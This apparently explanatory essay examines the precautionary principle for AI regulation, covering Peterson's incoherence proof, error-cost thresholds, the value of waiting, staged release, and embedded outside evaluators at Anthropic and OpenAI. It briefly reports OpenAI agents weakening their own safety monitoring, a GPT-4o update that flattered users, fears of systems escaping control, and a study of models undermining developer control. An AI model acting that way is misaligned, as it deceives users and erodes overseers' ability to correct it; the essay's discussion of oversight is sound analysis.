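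The cancer system might well qualify too. Nobody knows in advance which patients will be among the seven. Each patient with cancer can expect the chance of a missed diagnosis to fall from 20% to 12%, so all of them have a reason to accept the change. That would not be true if the seven all had the same rare type of tumour that the system is bad at detecting. Patients with that tumour would be taking a risk for the benefit of others. If the hospital can identify them, it should have a doctor read their scans.

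Hansson's test also makes the 10,000 systems less troubling if the people at risk benefit from them, because the benefits accumulate along with the harms. The test is the most promising answer to the problem of small chances, but it gives up the strict rule, because it lets people impose risks that will sometimes end in harm. A regulator applying it also needs to know roughly who will gain and who will lose, which is impossible for a harm that nobody has thought of.

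### Peterson's proof

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), Martin Peterson argues that even a precautionary rule that tolerates small risks conflicts with basic conditions on rational choice. He treats the principle as a rule for choosing between actions when people can say which disaster is more likely but can't give exact probabilities. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four conditions in Peterson's stronger theorem:

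- **Precaution.** If two actions could lead to equally bad disasters, choose the one whose disaster is less likely, as long as the likelihoods aren't negligible and the difference between them is large enough.
- **Dominance.** Don't prefer an action if another would turn out at least as well whatever happens.
- **Total order.** Be able to compare any two actions, and do so consistently. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C, a property called transitivity.
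- **Archimedes.** Some increase in the likelihood of a disaster can be exactly offset by a better chance of a good ordinary outcome instead of a worse one.

Peterson proved that these four conditions contradict each other. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) presents a later version in which the conflict is easiest to see. This version drops Dominance and requires only that the benefit make up for the extra danger.

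Suppose a government is choosing an AI system to run its electricity grid. The argument doesn't require numerical likelihoods, but they make it easier to follow. System 0 has a 10 in 10,000 chance of causing a deadly blackout. System 1 has an 11 in 10,000 chance but is more likely to make electricity much cheaper, so the government considers it at least as good as System 0. With each later system, the chance of a deadly blackout rises by another 1 in 10,000 and the prospect of cheap electricity improves, so the government considers each at least as good as the one before. By System 10, the chance of a deadly blackout is 20 in 10,000.

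By transitivity, System 10 is at least as good as System 0. But its chance of disaster is twice as high. If that difference is large enough for the precaution condition to apply, System 0 must be better than System 10, which is a contradiction. This happens because each increase along the way was too small for the condition to apply, even though the total increase is large enough.

### Which condition should defenders of precaution give up?

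Peterson (2017) points out in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, a reply to Boyer-Kassem, that nobody in this debate has found an error in the proof. Defenders of the principle have to reject one of the proof's conditions, and they usually choose the Archimedes condition.

Boyer-Kassem argues that anyone who accepts the precautionary principle has already rejected Peterson's condition, because the principle singles out disasters on the grounds that ordinary benefits can't make up for them. If that is right, Peterson has shown only that the principle conflicts with a condition its supporters never held. The philosopher Daniel Steel, a leading defender of the principle, objects more narrowly that people who know only that one outcome is "good" and another "catastrophic" can't say what would exactly offset a change in likelihood.

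Stefánsson's version avoids Steel's objection, since the government can be sure that a benefit is large enough without calculating the exact size required. He answers Boyer-Kassem by pointing out that most people already make such trade-offs. They support AI research despite warnings that it could lead to catastrophe, because they also hope for fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses. Someone who rejects even the weaker condition must refuse any non-negligible increase in the danger, whatever the benefit. Few defenders of precaution want to hold that position, although it is consistent.

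Boyer-Kassem also questions whether the precaution condition represents precaution properly, because it is based only on the most likely disaster for each action. His example is a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose, with invented figures, that one repair method could kill the team in only one way, with a 10% chance, while another could kill them in any of five ways, with a 5% chance each. Under the condition, the team should use the second method because 5% is less than 10%, even though that method's total risk is 25%. Stefánsson replies that the five ways of dying should count as one outcome. He accepts that the condition fits only simple cases with one disaster per action, but a general principle that leads to a contradiction in simple cases still has a problem.

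Another objection is that the proof assumes people know what could happen. Defenders of precaution often care most about cases like CFCs, where nobody had thought of the harm. Stefánsson agrees that the proof doesn't cover these cases, but he adds that nobody has yet formulated a precise and plausible decision rule for them, precautionary or otherwise.

The government could also stop comparing differences and ignore any chance of disaster below a set limit. This avoids the contradiction with transitivity. But Stefánsson shows that a planner who does this can't safely evaluate policies one at a time, because the best choices in each case may not be the best overall. The planner would have to consider every policy together, which nobody can do. The regulator with 10,000 approvals had much the same problem.

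### Gardiner's conditions for preparing for the worst

Some defenders respond by limiting precaution to the cases where it makes most sense. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a "core" precautionary principle based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following this rule in every decision would be absurd. Nobody would cross a road to buy food, for example, because the worst outcome is being killed by a car. Gardiner therefore applies it only when four conditions hold, three of which come from the political philosopher John Rawls.

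A hiring tool that ranks job applicants and an advanced AI system that some experts fear could escape human control are very different tests of these conditions:

| Condition | Hiring tool | System feared to be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable probabilities | Mostly fails | Holds |
| People care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees | Fails | Disputed |
| The other options could have unacceptable results | Disputed | Holds |
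| The feared outcomes are realistic | Holds | Disputed |

An employer can run the hiring tool on past applications and compare how often it rejects qualified people from different groups. Estimating what would happen if every employer used the same tool is harder, so the first condition is still partly met. For the advanced system, there are no records of similar cases to calculate a probability from, and experts' estimates are largely judgment.

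The second condition concerns how much people would give up for safety. In hiring, the cautious option is presumably to keep human recruiters, but they can be biased too, and applicants would care a great deal about a fairer process. With advanced AI, someone content with life today might see further gains as minor compared with survival, but someone with an incurable disease might not. People also disagree about whether refusing to build such a system guarantees anything, since a less careful developer might build it instead.

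Unfair rejection can seriously damage a person's life, and some people regard any discrimination as unacceptable. Others would say that the employer can correct the tool and compensate the applicants, so the harm isn't bad enough to justify considering only the worst case. Human extinction is unacceptable on almost any view.

The fourth condition excludes far-fetched fears. The health algorithm shows that bias in a hiring tool is realistic. The central disagreement about catastrophic AI is whether it meets this condition. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, doubts that the evidence is strong enough to trigger a precautionary rule, because experts disagree so much about the dangers. But OpenAI's agents have already weakened their own safety monitoring after misreading routine instructions. These incidents make some loss of control realistic, but they don't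 show whether it could grow into a threat to everyone.

Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't apply to the hiring tool, which the employer should assess like any other risk. It might apply to the advanced system, but only for people who already accept that the danger is realistic and the benefits are worth giving up. Supporters and opponents of a ban disagree on those two points, so the principle is unlikely to change many minds.

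### Steel's test of consistency

Steel's proposal addresses paralysis more directly. He thinks a precaution should be proportionate to the threat, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also condemn it. Efficiency means that people should prefer the less costly precautions among those that pass this test.

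Suppose an employer adopts the rule "don't use a hiring method if there is credible evidence that it may be seriously unfair". This rules out both the tool and a return to human recruiters, so it fails the consistency test. The employer could adopt the rule "if a method may be seriously unfair, check its results for different groups and correct what you find". The checks are unlikely to cause serious unfairness themselves, so this rule can pass the test, and it applies equally to software and people. If checking a sample works as well as checking every decision, efficiency is a reason to check only a sample.

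Sunstein's argument works against a rule that prohibits every plausible harm from the cancer system, because keeping the doctors also leads to missed cancers. But it doesn't show that every precautionary rule is paralysing. A rule that applies only to catastrophes wouldn't cover either choice at the hospital, and could still restrict a system that might kill millions of people. Sunstein doesn't object to milder rules that balance the risks on both sides, though he thinks they lose most of what made the principle distinctive.

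Whether a restriction on the system feared to be catastrophic passes Steel's test depends on the restriction's effects. If one country stops its own developers and a reckless rival goes ahead, the restriction might itself plausibly lead to catastrophe, and so fail the test. An agreement that also bound the rival would be much more likely to pass.

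## Can precaution work by weighing the costs of both errors?

A regulator can mistakenly approve a harmful AI system or mistakenly prohibit a harmless or beneficial one. Under a strict no-harm rule, the regulator considers only the first mistake. Some milder versions of precaution require considering both, which lets the regulator avoid paralysis. The regulator accepts that every choice may hurt someone, and compares how likely and how serious each mistake would be.

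### A threshold for prohibition

Suppose a system is either harmful or harmless, and the regulator must approve or prohibit it. Let q be the probability that it is harmful. Let M be the cost of wrongful approval and F the cost of wrongful prohibition, each measured by how much worse things turn out than if the regulator had decided correctly. Approving the system has an expected cost of qM, and prohibiting it has an expected cost of (1 − q)F. Prohibition is therefore the better choice when

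qM > (1 − q)F

which rearranges to

q > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so the regulator should prohibit only systems that are more likely than not to be harmful. If M is 99 times F, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, and the regulator should prohibit even a system with a 2% chance of being harmful. This is a strong argument for precaution because it doesn't depend on fear or dislike of new technology. When one mistake is far worse than the other, it makes sense to act long before anyone has proved that the danger is real.

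The threshold keeps falling as M grows. It is 1 in a million if M is 999,999 times F, and it approaches zero if M grows without limit. Any chance of harm would then justify prohibition, whatever the benefits, and nobody can show that the chance is exactly zero. But prohibition might also have a tiny chance of leading to an equally terrible outcome, for example by blocking a system that would have helped stop a pandemic. In that case both expected losses are infinite, and comparing them can't settle whether to prohibit.

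One remedy is a floor, a probability below which the regulator ignores a risk. With a floor of 1 in a million, the regulator can approve ordinary software without proving that it could never cause a catastrophe. But if M is still infinite above the floor, the regulator would have to prohibit a system with a 2 in a million chance of disaster even if it would save thousands of lives, yet could ignore a chance of 0.9 in a million. For a new kind of AI system, nobody has the data to tell these two probabilities apart.

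Treating M as finite is more sensible, because a large enough benefit can then outweigh a small enough risk. But this still requires measuring tiny probabilities, which is difficult. If a wrongful prohibition would kill 8,000 people and a wrongful approval would kill all 8 billion, the threshold is again about 1 in a million.

### Red, amber and green zones

The threshold doesn't account for how good the evidence is or whether it is worth waiting for more. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, adds both considerations by treating the regulator as someone trying to detect a signal in noise, like a radar operator deciding whether a faint mark on the screen is an aircraft.

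In this model, a study of an AI system produces a score. Harmful systems tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, so the regulator has to choose a cutoff and prohibit every system above it. A lower cutoff catches more harmful systems and blocks more harmless ones. How well the study can separate the two groups depends on

d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / standard deviation

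where the standard deviation measures how widely scores vary within each group. If d′ is 0, the study is no better than tossing a coin.

The cutoff with the lowest expected cost is the score at which

(chance of this score if harmful) / (chance of this score if harmless) = (1 − q)F / qM

Here q is the probability of harm before the study. The cutoff is equivalent to the earlier threshold, because a score above it raises the probability of harm above F/(F + M).

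Suppose q is 10%, d′ is 1 and M is nine times F. The right-hand side is exactly 1, so the best cutoff is halfway between the two averages. If scores are normally distributed, the regulator prohibits 69% of harmful systems and 31% of harmless ones. If M is instead 99 times F, the best cutoff is so low that the regulator prohibits 99.8% of harmful systems and 97% of harmless ones, so there is little point in doing the study.

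Kaivanto calls this extreme the red zone. The expected cost of wrongful approval is so much greater than that of wrongful prohibition that the regulator should prohibit the system without waiting for better evidence. In the green zone, the imbalance is reversed and the regulator should approve without waiting. Between them is an amber zone, where the evidence could still change the decision and the regulator should wait and monitor.

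The boundaries depend on how small a chance of a surprising result the regulator is prepared to ignore. Suppose a case is red if even a harmless system would have at most a 1% chance of passing the study, and green if even a harmful system would have at most a 1% chance of failing it. Kaivanto's formula then gives these boundaries:

| Quality of the study (d′) | Red if qM is at least this many times (1 − q)F | Green if (1 − q)F is at least this many times qM |
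|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | about 770 | about 770 |

The more reliably studies can separate harmful systems from harmless ones, the more worthwhile it is to wait for their results, and the wider the amber zone becomes. At d′ = 0 the zone disappears, and the regulator should prohibit whenever qM is greater than (1 − q)F and approve whenever it is smaller. Kaivanto uses this to explain why debates about AI could become polarised. People who don't trust the science at all will ignore its results and go by how bad they think each error would be, so some will want to remove every restriction and others to shut AI development down.

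The model also helps explain why a precautionary principle was needed. Scientists conventionally use the same 5% threshold for statistical significance whether a missed effect would be trivial or disastrous. With d′ = 1, a study using that threshold would miss 74% of harmful systems. Kaivanto describes the precautionary principle as a patch for the gap between this convention and what policy makers need. If scientists reported probabilities instead, and policy makers combined them with the costs of each error, the principle would be unnecessary.

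Both costs depend on what the regulator would do, since a complete ban costs more than a limit on the number of users. Kaivanto therefore assesses each possible measure separately, then chooses the one with the greatest net benefit among those that qualify. The calculation also includes any harm from the precaution itself. For example, when governments phased out CFCs to protect the ozone layer, manufacturers turned to substitutes. Some proved toxic to laboratory animals, and some were many times more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Counting such effects raises F and lowers M, so a measure with serious side effects is less likely to qualify.

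### The case for innovation

Critics of precaution think that regulators routinely underestimate F. Since 2013 a group of European industrial companies has promoted an "innovation principle", under which EU institutions should fully assess and address the effect of their proposals on innovation. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) contrasts a red-light legal default, under which developers need permission to go ahead, with a green-light default, under which they don't. The US think tank ITIF (2019) favours the green light for AI and warns that policies aimed at "hypothetical worst-case scenarios" would slow its development and adoption.

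Waymo's safety record shows how large the losses from prohibition could be. If the company's comparison with human drivers is right, keeping its cars off the road would have led to about 55 more crashes causing serious injury or death. The people hurt in those crashes would not have known that a driverless car might have spared them, and few would have blamed the regulator, whereas someone injured by a driverless car knows whom to blame. A regulator who wants to avoid criticism therefore has a reason to fear wrongful approval more than wrongful prohibition, even when the prohibition would injure more people.

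Benefits can also be as hard to foresee as harms. An assessor who adds an allowance to M for unforeseen harms should likewise add one to F for unexpected uses.

This is a good reason to count lost benefits in full, which is how Kaivanto understands the weak form of the innovation principle. That principle is compatible with weak precaution, which adds possible harms to the same calculation. A regulator can follow both, approving some systems and prohibiting others.

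Weighing the costs of both errors can't reconcile the strongest positions for and against precaution. In testimony to a US Senate committee in 2002, Brent Blackwelder of Friends of the Earth defended a version of precaution that blocks risky activities until scientific evidence shows that the damage "will not occur". Kaivanto places ITIF's 2019 report, which argues that speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits, at the other extreme. The report draws on Adam Thierer, who would allow innovation unless someone makes a compelling case that it will bring serious harm, and would deal with any problems later. Kaivanto compares such positions to treating one of the two costs as infinite, which means the other cost can't affect the decision.

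Thierer's default has an exception for serious harm, but it puts the burden of proof on the people who fear the harm, and they may not be able to meet it while a technology is new. Dealing with problems later is reasonable for a triage model that the hospital can switch off, but it is a poor plan for damage that nobody can undo.

### What waiting is worth

A regulator can also postpone the decision. In their 1974 paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why waiting can be valuable. A country that preserves a wilderness can still develop it later, but it can't undo the development. If people may learn more about the wilderness's value in the meantime, preserving it for now has an additional benefit, because they can still act on what they learn. This is true even if they aren't averse to risk.

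To apply the same reasoning to AI, suppose a system would produce a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 30% chance of causing a permanent loss of 50 when released. A full release can't be withdrawn. If the regulator waits during the first period, it gives up that period's benefit, but may find out before the second period whether the system is harmful.

The regulator could also run a trial with a tenth of the users, which would produce a tenth of the benefit and, if the system is harmful, a tenth of the loss. It would then release the system to everyone if the trial showed that it was harmless, and otherwise withdraw it. The options have these expected values:

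| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 10 + 10 − 0.3 × 50 | 5 |
| Wait, and the truth emerges | 0 + 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
| Wait, and the truth doesn't emerge | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| Run a trial that reveals the truth | 1 − 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 10 | 6.5 |
| Run the same trial, but any use causes the whole loss | 1 − 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 | −7 |

If the regulator doesn't learn the truth during the wait, it shouldn't release the system in the second period either, because only one period of benefit would be left and the expected net benefit would be 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −5.

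Under the simple threshold, the regulator would have released the system immediately. Prohibiting a harmless system loses 20 in benefits, and approving a harmful one causes a net loss of 50 − 20 = 30, so the threshold is 20/(20 + 30), or 40%. The 30% chance of harm is below that, and releasing the system is better than prohibiting it forever. But waiting is better still if the regulator will learn whether the system is harmful, because it can then avoid the loss in the 30% of cases where it is. Kaivanto includes the value of this lost opportunity to learn in the loss from wrongful approval.

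According to OECD's *Quasi-option value*, there is nothing to gain from waiting if nobody can resolve the ignorance. Here, waiting is worth 7 times the chance that the truth emerges, and immediate release is worth 5, so waiting is better only if that chance is above 5/7, or about 71%. A regulator that orders a pause with no plan to learn from it may therefore do worse than one that approves the system.

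The choice between waiting and running a trial also depends on how people learn. If outside research will reveal the truth anyway, waiting is slightly better, because nobody gets hurt in the meantime. If people can learn only by using the system, waiting has no value and the trial is clearly best. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) describes earlier models that led to opposite recommendations partly for this reason. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that knowledge about disasters arrives with time, which favours delay. Gans assumed that people learn by adopting AI and can still reverse course, which can favour adopting it faster.

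The conclusion changes in the last row of the table, where any use can trigger the whole loss, as might happen with a system that could escape human control. A small trial then carries the full danger but brings only a tenth of the first period's benefit, so it is the worst option, well below even immediate release to everyone. The regulator could raise the trial's value from −7 to −4 by releasing the system to everyone after the loss had happened, since there would be nothing left to lose, but the trial would still be the worst option. Guerreiro and colleagues similarly find that if nobody can reverse the first release, the regulator's best policy is either to allow the system or to forbid it.

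Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied damage that builds up gradually as consumption adds to a stock of something harmful. In such cases, the prospect of better science is a reason to hold back now, to keep more options open, but also a reason to worry less, because people will be better able to adjust later. According to Kaivanto's account, greater scientific uncertainty is sure to justify more caution today if people's "prudence", which measures how strongly they save when the future becomes riskier, is at least twice their aversion to risk. In a common textbook model, where a single number measures relative risk aversion, this condition holds only if that number is no higher than 1. Economists often assume higher values, so the prospect of learning more doesn't always favour precaution.

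There is little evidence on how much the value of waiting matters in practice. The OECD describes a study that found that uncertainty about the value of forests in Costa Rica justified preserving more of them. But this uncertainty mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about the forests' value, such as how much to count their benefits to the rest of the world.

Waiting can cause irreversible harm too. If the system in the example diagnosed cancer, the first period's benefit of 10 would include finding tumours that doctors miss while the regulator waits for evidence. The OECD makes a similar point about climate change, where money spent on prevention may be impossible to recover, but the damage from warming during a delay cannot be undone either.

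### When the costs and the probability are unknown

All these calculations started with figures for F, M and q, which regulators often lack. Suppose experts' estimates of q for a new system range from 0.1% to 10%, and their estimates of M range from 9 to 999 times F. The threshold then ranges from 10% down to 0.1%, so an official could find figures to support either approving or prohibiting the system, whichever they wanted. A spread this wide wouldn't be unusual, judging by the energy studies that Stirling described.

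Kaivanto acknowledges that opposing interest groups will contest the costs, the quality of the evidence and the tolerance for surprise. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, warn that groups may try to exploit a lack of scientific evidence, and that governments can use the principle to disguise protectionism. A developer will tend to argue for a low q and a high F, and a domestic rival of a foreign developer may argue for the reverse.

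Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, makes the more basic criticism that regulation based on managing risk can't prevent harms that nobody could have known about beforehand. AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024) sets out the reasoning. To manage a harm, people first have to define it and explain how it arises. They also have to detect it and design a measure that reliably prevents or reduces it at a reasonable cost. People can't complete the first step for large language models, because the models' uses are too varied to list and even their developers can't explain particular outputs. Risk management will therefore mostly deal with harms that people have already seen, such as bias and inaccuracy.

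Howell recommends rules for specific uses, insurance, and compensation after something goes wrong, rather than a general system of risk management. Howell considers some harm inevitable while society learns about the technology.

Howell's criticism is right about ignorance. M and q leave out any harm that nobody has thought of, however carefully a regulator multiplies the listed costs and probabilities. But the proposed alternative has the same gap, because an insurer needs some idea of how likely a harm is and how much it will cost in order to set a premium. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

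Compensation has its own limits. A company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and no payment brings back a patient who has died. The prospect of paying also does little to restrain a developer who believes the harm won't happen. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, so they release some systems that a regulator would hold back, even if they must pay for all the damage. Compensation is worth having for harms that get past every other safeguard, but it isn't a substitute for deciding whether to allow a system.

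AEI's article accepts that someone has to make that decision. It says regulators should consider the worst outcomes of releasing the system and of not releasing it, including lost benefits, and step in when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. This approach still compares wrongful approval with wrongful prohibition, but it relies on judgment instead of a formula.

The two sides also agree to a surprising extent about general-purpose models. Regulators in many countries run "sandboxes", in which companies can test new products on a limited scale under supervision. Kaivanto sees these as a way to keep both possible costs small enough for a case to stay in the amber zone, but considers them a bad fit for AI foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build applications, because their uses are so open-ended that nobody can credibly identify the costs of error. AEI's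 *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) likewise recommends regulating specific applications. A regulator can at least roughly estimate the harm a dangerous delay would cause and the time faster sorting would save for the hospital's triage model, but there is no single F or M to estimate for the language model underneath it.

### Why rough figures can still help

Defenders of weighing can reply that the decision doesn't always require precise numbers. Suppose experts disagree about whether a system's chance of serious harm is 5% or 40%, but all agree that wrongful approval would be at least 99 times as bad as wrongful prohibition. The threshold for prohibiting the system is then a chance of harm no higher than 1%, so the regulator should prohibit it on any of their estimates. If the decision depends on which figures are right, the regulator at least knows which of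 them to investigate.

Kaivanto doesn't expect regulators to apply the model mechanically, and regards it mainly as a structure for reasoning. Unlike an unexplained decision, it lets other people see and challenge the assumptions. Suppose two officials both believe that a triage model has a 0.5% chance of causing serious harm. One thinks wrongful approval would be 99 times as bad as wrongful prohibition, which gives a threshold of 1%, and votes to approve. The other thinks it would be 999 times as bad, which gives a threshold of 0.1%, and votes to prohibit. They agree about the science but disagree about how bad a dangerous delay is compared with slower treatment for everyone, so they should be asking patients and doctors about that comparison. Without the calculation, they might accuse each other of ignoring the science and ask for another study.

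## How far can staged release and monitoring replace foresight?

Regulators who can't predict a system's effects can use staged release. They let a few people use it, or allow it for a few tasks, and widen its use only as evidence about its effects comes in.

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University, described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can't easily predict what a technology will do until it is highly developed and in wide use, but by then they depend on it and find it hard to change. The hospital could drop its triage model in an afternoon during the first month of use. After five years, it might have fewer nurses who can sort patients without the model. Collingridge recommended proceeding by trial and error, with flexible designs and small steps, so that people learn quickly and mistakes do little damage.

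Restrictions can make the dilemma worse. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), from prof serious, a chartered engineer's newsletter, describes a circle in which uncertainty justifies restrictions, which then prevent the experiments that would reduce it. For example, most of the evidence for the safety of Waymo's driverless taxis came from commercial use. The engineer still wants developers to prevent failures that have a credible technical basis, and objects only to rules based on conjecture.

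In place of such rules, prof serious proposes an observatory with access to data on how people use a technology and enough expertise to interpret it. Companies would report incidents and near misses, and people affected could also raise problems. The observatory would have a direct route to bodies that can quickly change a system or restrict its use. Epic's sepsis model suggests that this direct route is essential, because many hospitals kept using the model for years after researchers published its poor results.

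### What each stage needs

The hospital could begin by using its triage model only on weekday mornings, with a nurse checking every rating. Before the trial starts, it should write down what it will measure and which results would lead it to expand the trial, keep it the same size or switch the model off. Otherwise, managers who have already paid for the model may explain away bad results.

What a trial measures matters as much as its size. When OpenAI tested a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, it measured whether users liked the answers, which made the update look better than it was.

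Near misses provide evidence sooner than injuries do. Suppose the model gives a dangerously low rating to 1 patient in 500, and nurses catch 95% of these errors. Among 10,000 patients, the model will make about 20 such errors, and one will get past the nurses. A hospital that records only the errors nurses miss will have one case to study instead of 20. Reports also have to reach people outside the company promptly. Australia's government, for example, learned of the breach of its Medicare portal three months late.

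### How much does a safe record support?

Assessments before release are sometimes badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. In a 2025 talk, Strigini (2025) used invented figures to show how much this possibility matters. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one in every 100 flights. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model faces a risk of up to

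0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000

This is 10,000 times the risk for a model that is as safe as its certificate implies. Nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the certifiers were badly wrong. If they were, the model would probably have an accident within a few hundred flights, so even a short safe record would remove much of the doubt.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much further operation a safe record can support. Suppose the hospital buys a self-driving cart to carry medicines between wards. Its engineers are 90% confident that the cart has no design fault that could injure anyone. They don't know how dangerous such a fault would be, so the method assumes the level of danger that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

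A very dangerous cart would probably have injured someone in the trial, and a cart with an extremely rare fault probably wouldn't injure anyone in the next stage either. The worst case is in between. After one cart has run for two months without an accident, the worst case for the next ten months is a fault that causes an accident in about 17% of months. The chance of getting through those ten months safely is then

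(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.83¹²) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.83²) ≈ 94%

The lower part is the chance that a cart gets through the two-month trial, either because it has no fault or because the fault doesn't show. The upper part is the chance that it gets through all 12 months.

With 90% initial confidence, a safe record always supports about five times as much further operation at this level. The hospital can divide that operation among several carts:

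| Carts | Length of stage | Total safe operation by the end | Further operation supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | 2 cart-months | 10 cart-months |
| 5 | 2 months | 12 cart-months | 60 cart-months |
| 20 | 3 months | 72 cart-months | 360 cart-months |

Seven months of operation without an accident will be enough to support running 30 carts for a year. Staging doesn't change the 10% chance that the design is faulty, but it gives the hospital a good chance of discovering a fault while it has only a few carts.

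How much further operation a safe record can support depends heavily on the engineers' initial confidence. If they were only 50% confident at the start, they could be 95% confident about just a fifth as much operation as they had already completed. To be 95% confident about 100 times as much, they would have to be almost 95% confident before they began. Staged release therefore adds to foresight but can't replace it.

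Aircraft makers also can't test a new type enough before release to show that it will be safe for its whole lifetime. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights, whereas there might be only about 1,000 test flights before certification. Combined with good engineering evidence, those tests may be enough to support flying a small fleet for the first six months. If that fleet flies safely, its record supports flying a larger fleet for the next six months.

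A chatbot's user base can grow much faster than a fleet of aircraft. If 1,000 people test a chatbot for 60 days without a serious incident, the record covers 60,000 user-days. Even if the developer began with 90% confidence that the chatbot had no serious fault, this record would support only 300,000 more user-days of use. A release to 100 million people would reach that total in about four minutes. A staged release is therefore of little use unless the developer limits growth, even though adding users costs almost nothing.

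A single accident removes the confidence the calculation provides. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable when the accident happens early. If a driverless car is meant to have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a strong warning. But their method doesn't suit the triage model, which everyone expects to make some mistakes. The hospital would have to compare the model's error rate with a limit instead.

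### When the system changes between stages

The calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it will change. That is plausible for a cart in a hospital corridor, but not for a product with frequent updates. Bishop and colleagues suggest that a developer could still use the old record by showing convincingly that a change doesn't make the system less safe. This can be hard to show. Waymo's tests, for example, missed the school-bus fault in an ordinary update.

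*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much evidence a driverless vehicle's past record provides when the vehicle moves to a new setting. In its example, assessors start with 80% confidence in the vehicle's safety. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new setting, their confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 89.9%, but further evidence from the old setting adds little. Difficult situations in the example are less common in the new setting than in the old one. A move in the other direction, such as from quiet suburbs to a crowded city centre, would justify less reliance on the old record.

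### Who watches now?

In a regulatory sandbox under the EU's AI Act, the supervising authority can suspend a test if it finds a significant risk that can't be reduced. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith doesn't face fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to other people. A sandbox would suit the hospital's triage model better than a general-purpose model, because the triage model has a clear purpose and identifiable patients.

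Developers of the most advanced models mostly set their own rules for when to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. The scores measure written promises rather than what the companies do, and some policies may have improved since. But if a company promises only to consider pausing, outsiders can't tell which results would make it stop.

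Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before public release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests couldn't have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer's staff may use a model long before the public does, so the first stage of release is inside the company.

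In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

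METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

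The arrangement has already produced a public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If Anthropic controlled METR's conclusions, it would have had good reason to keep that out of the review.

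OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

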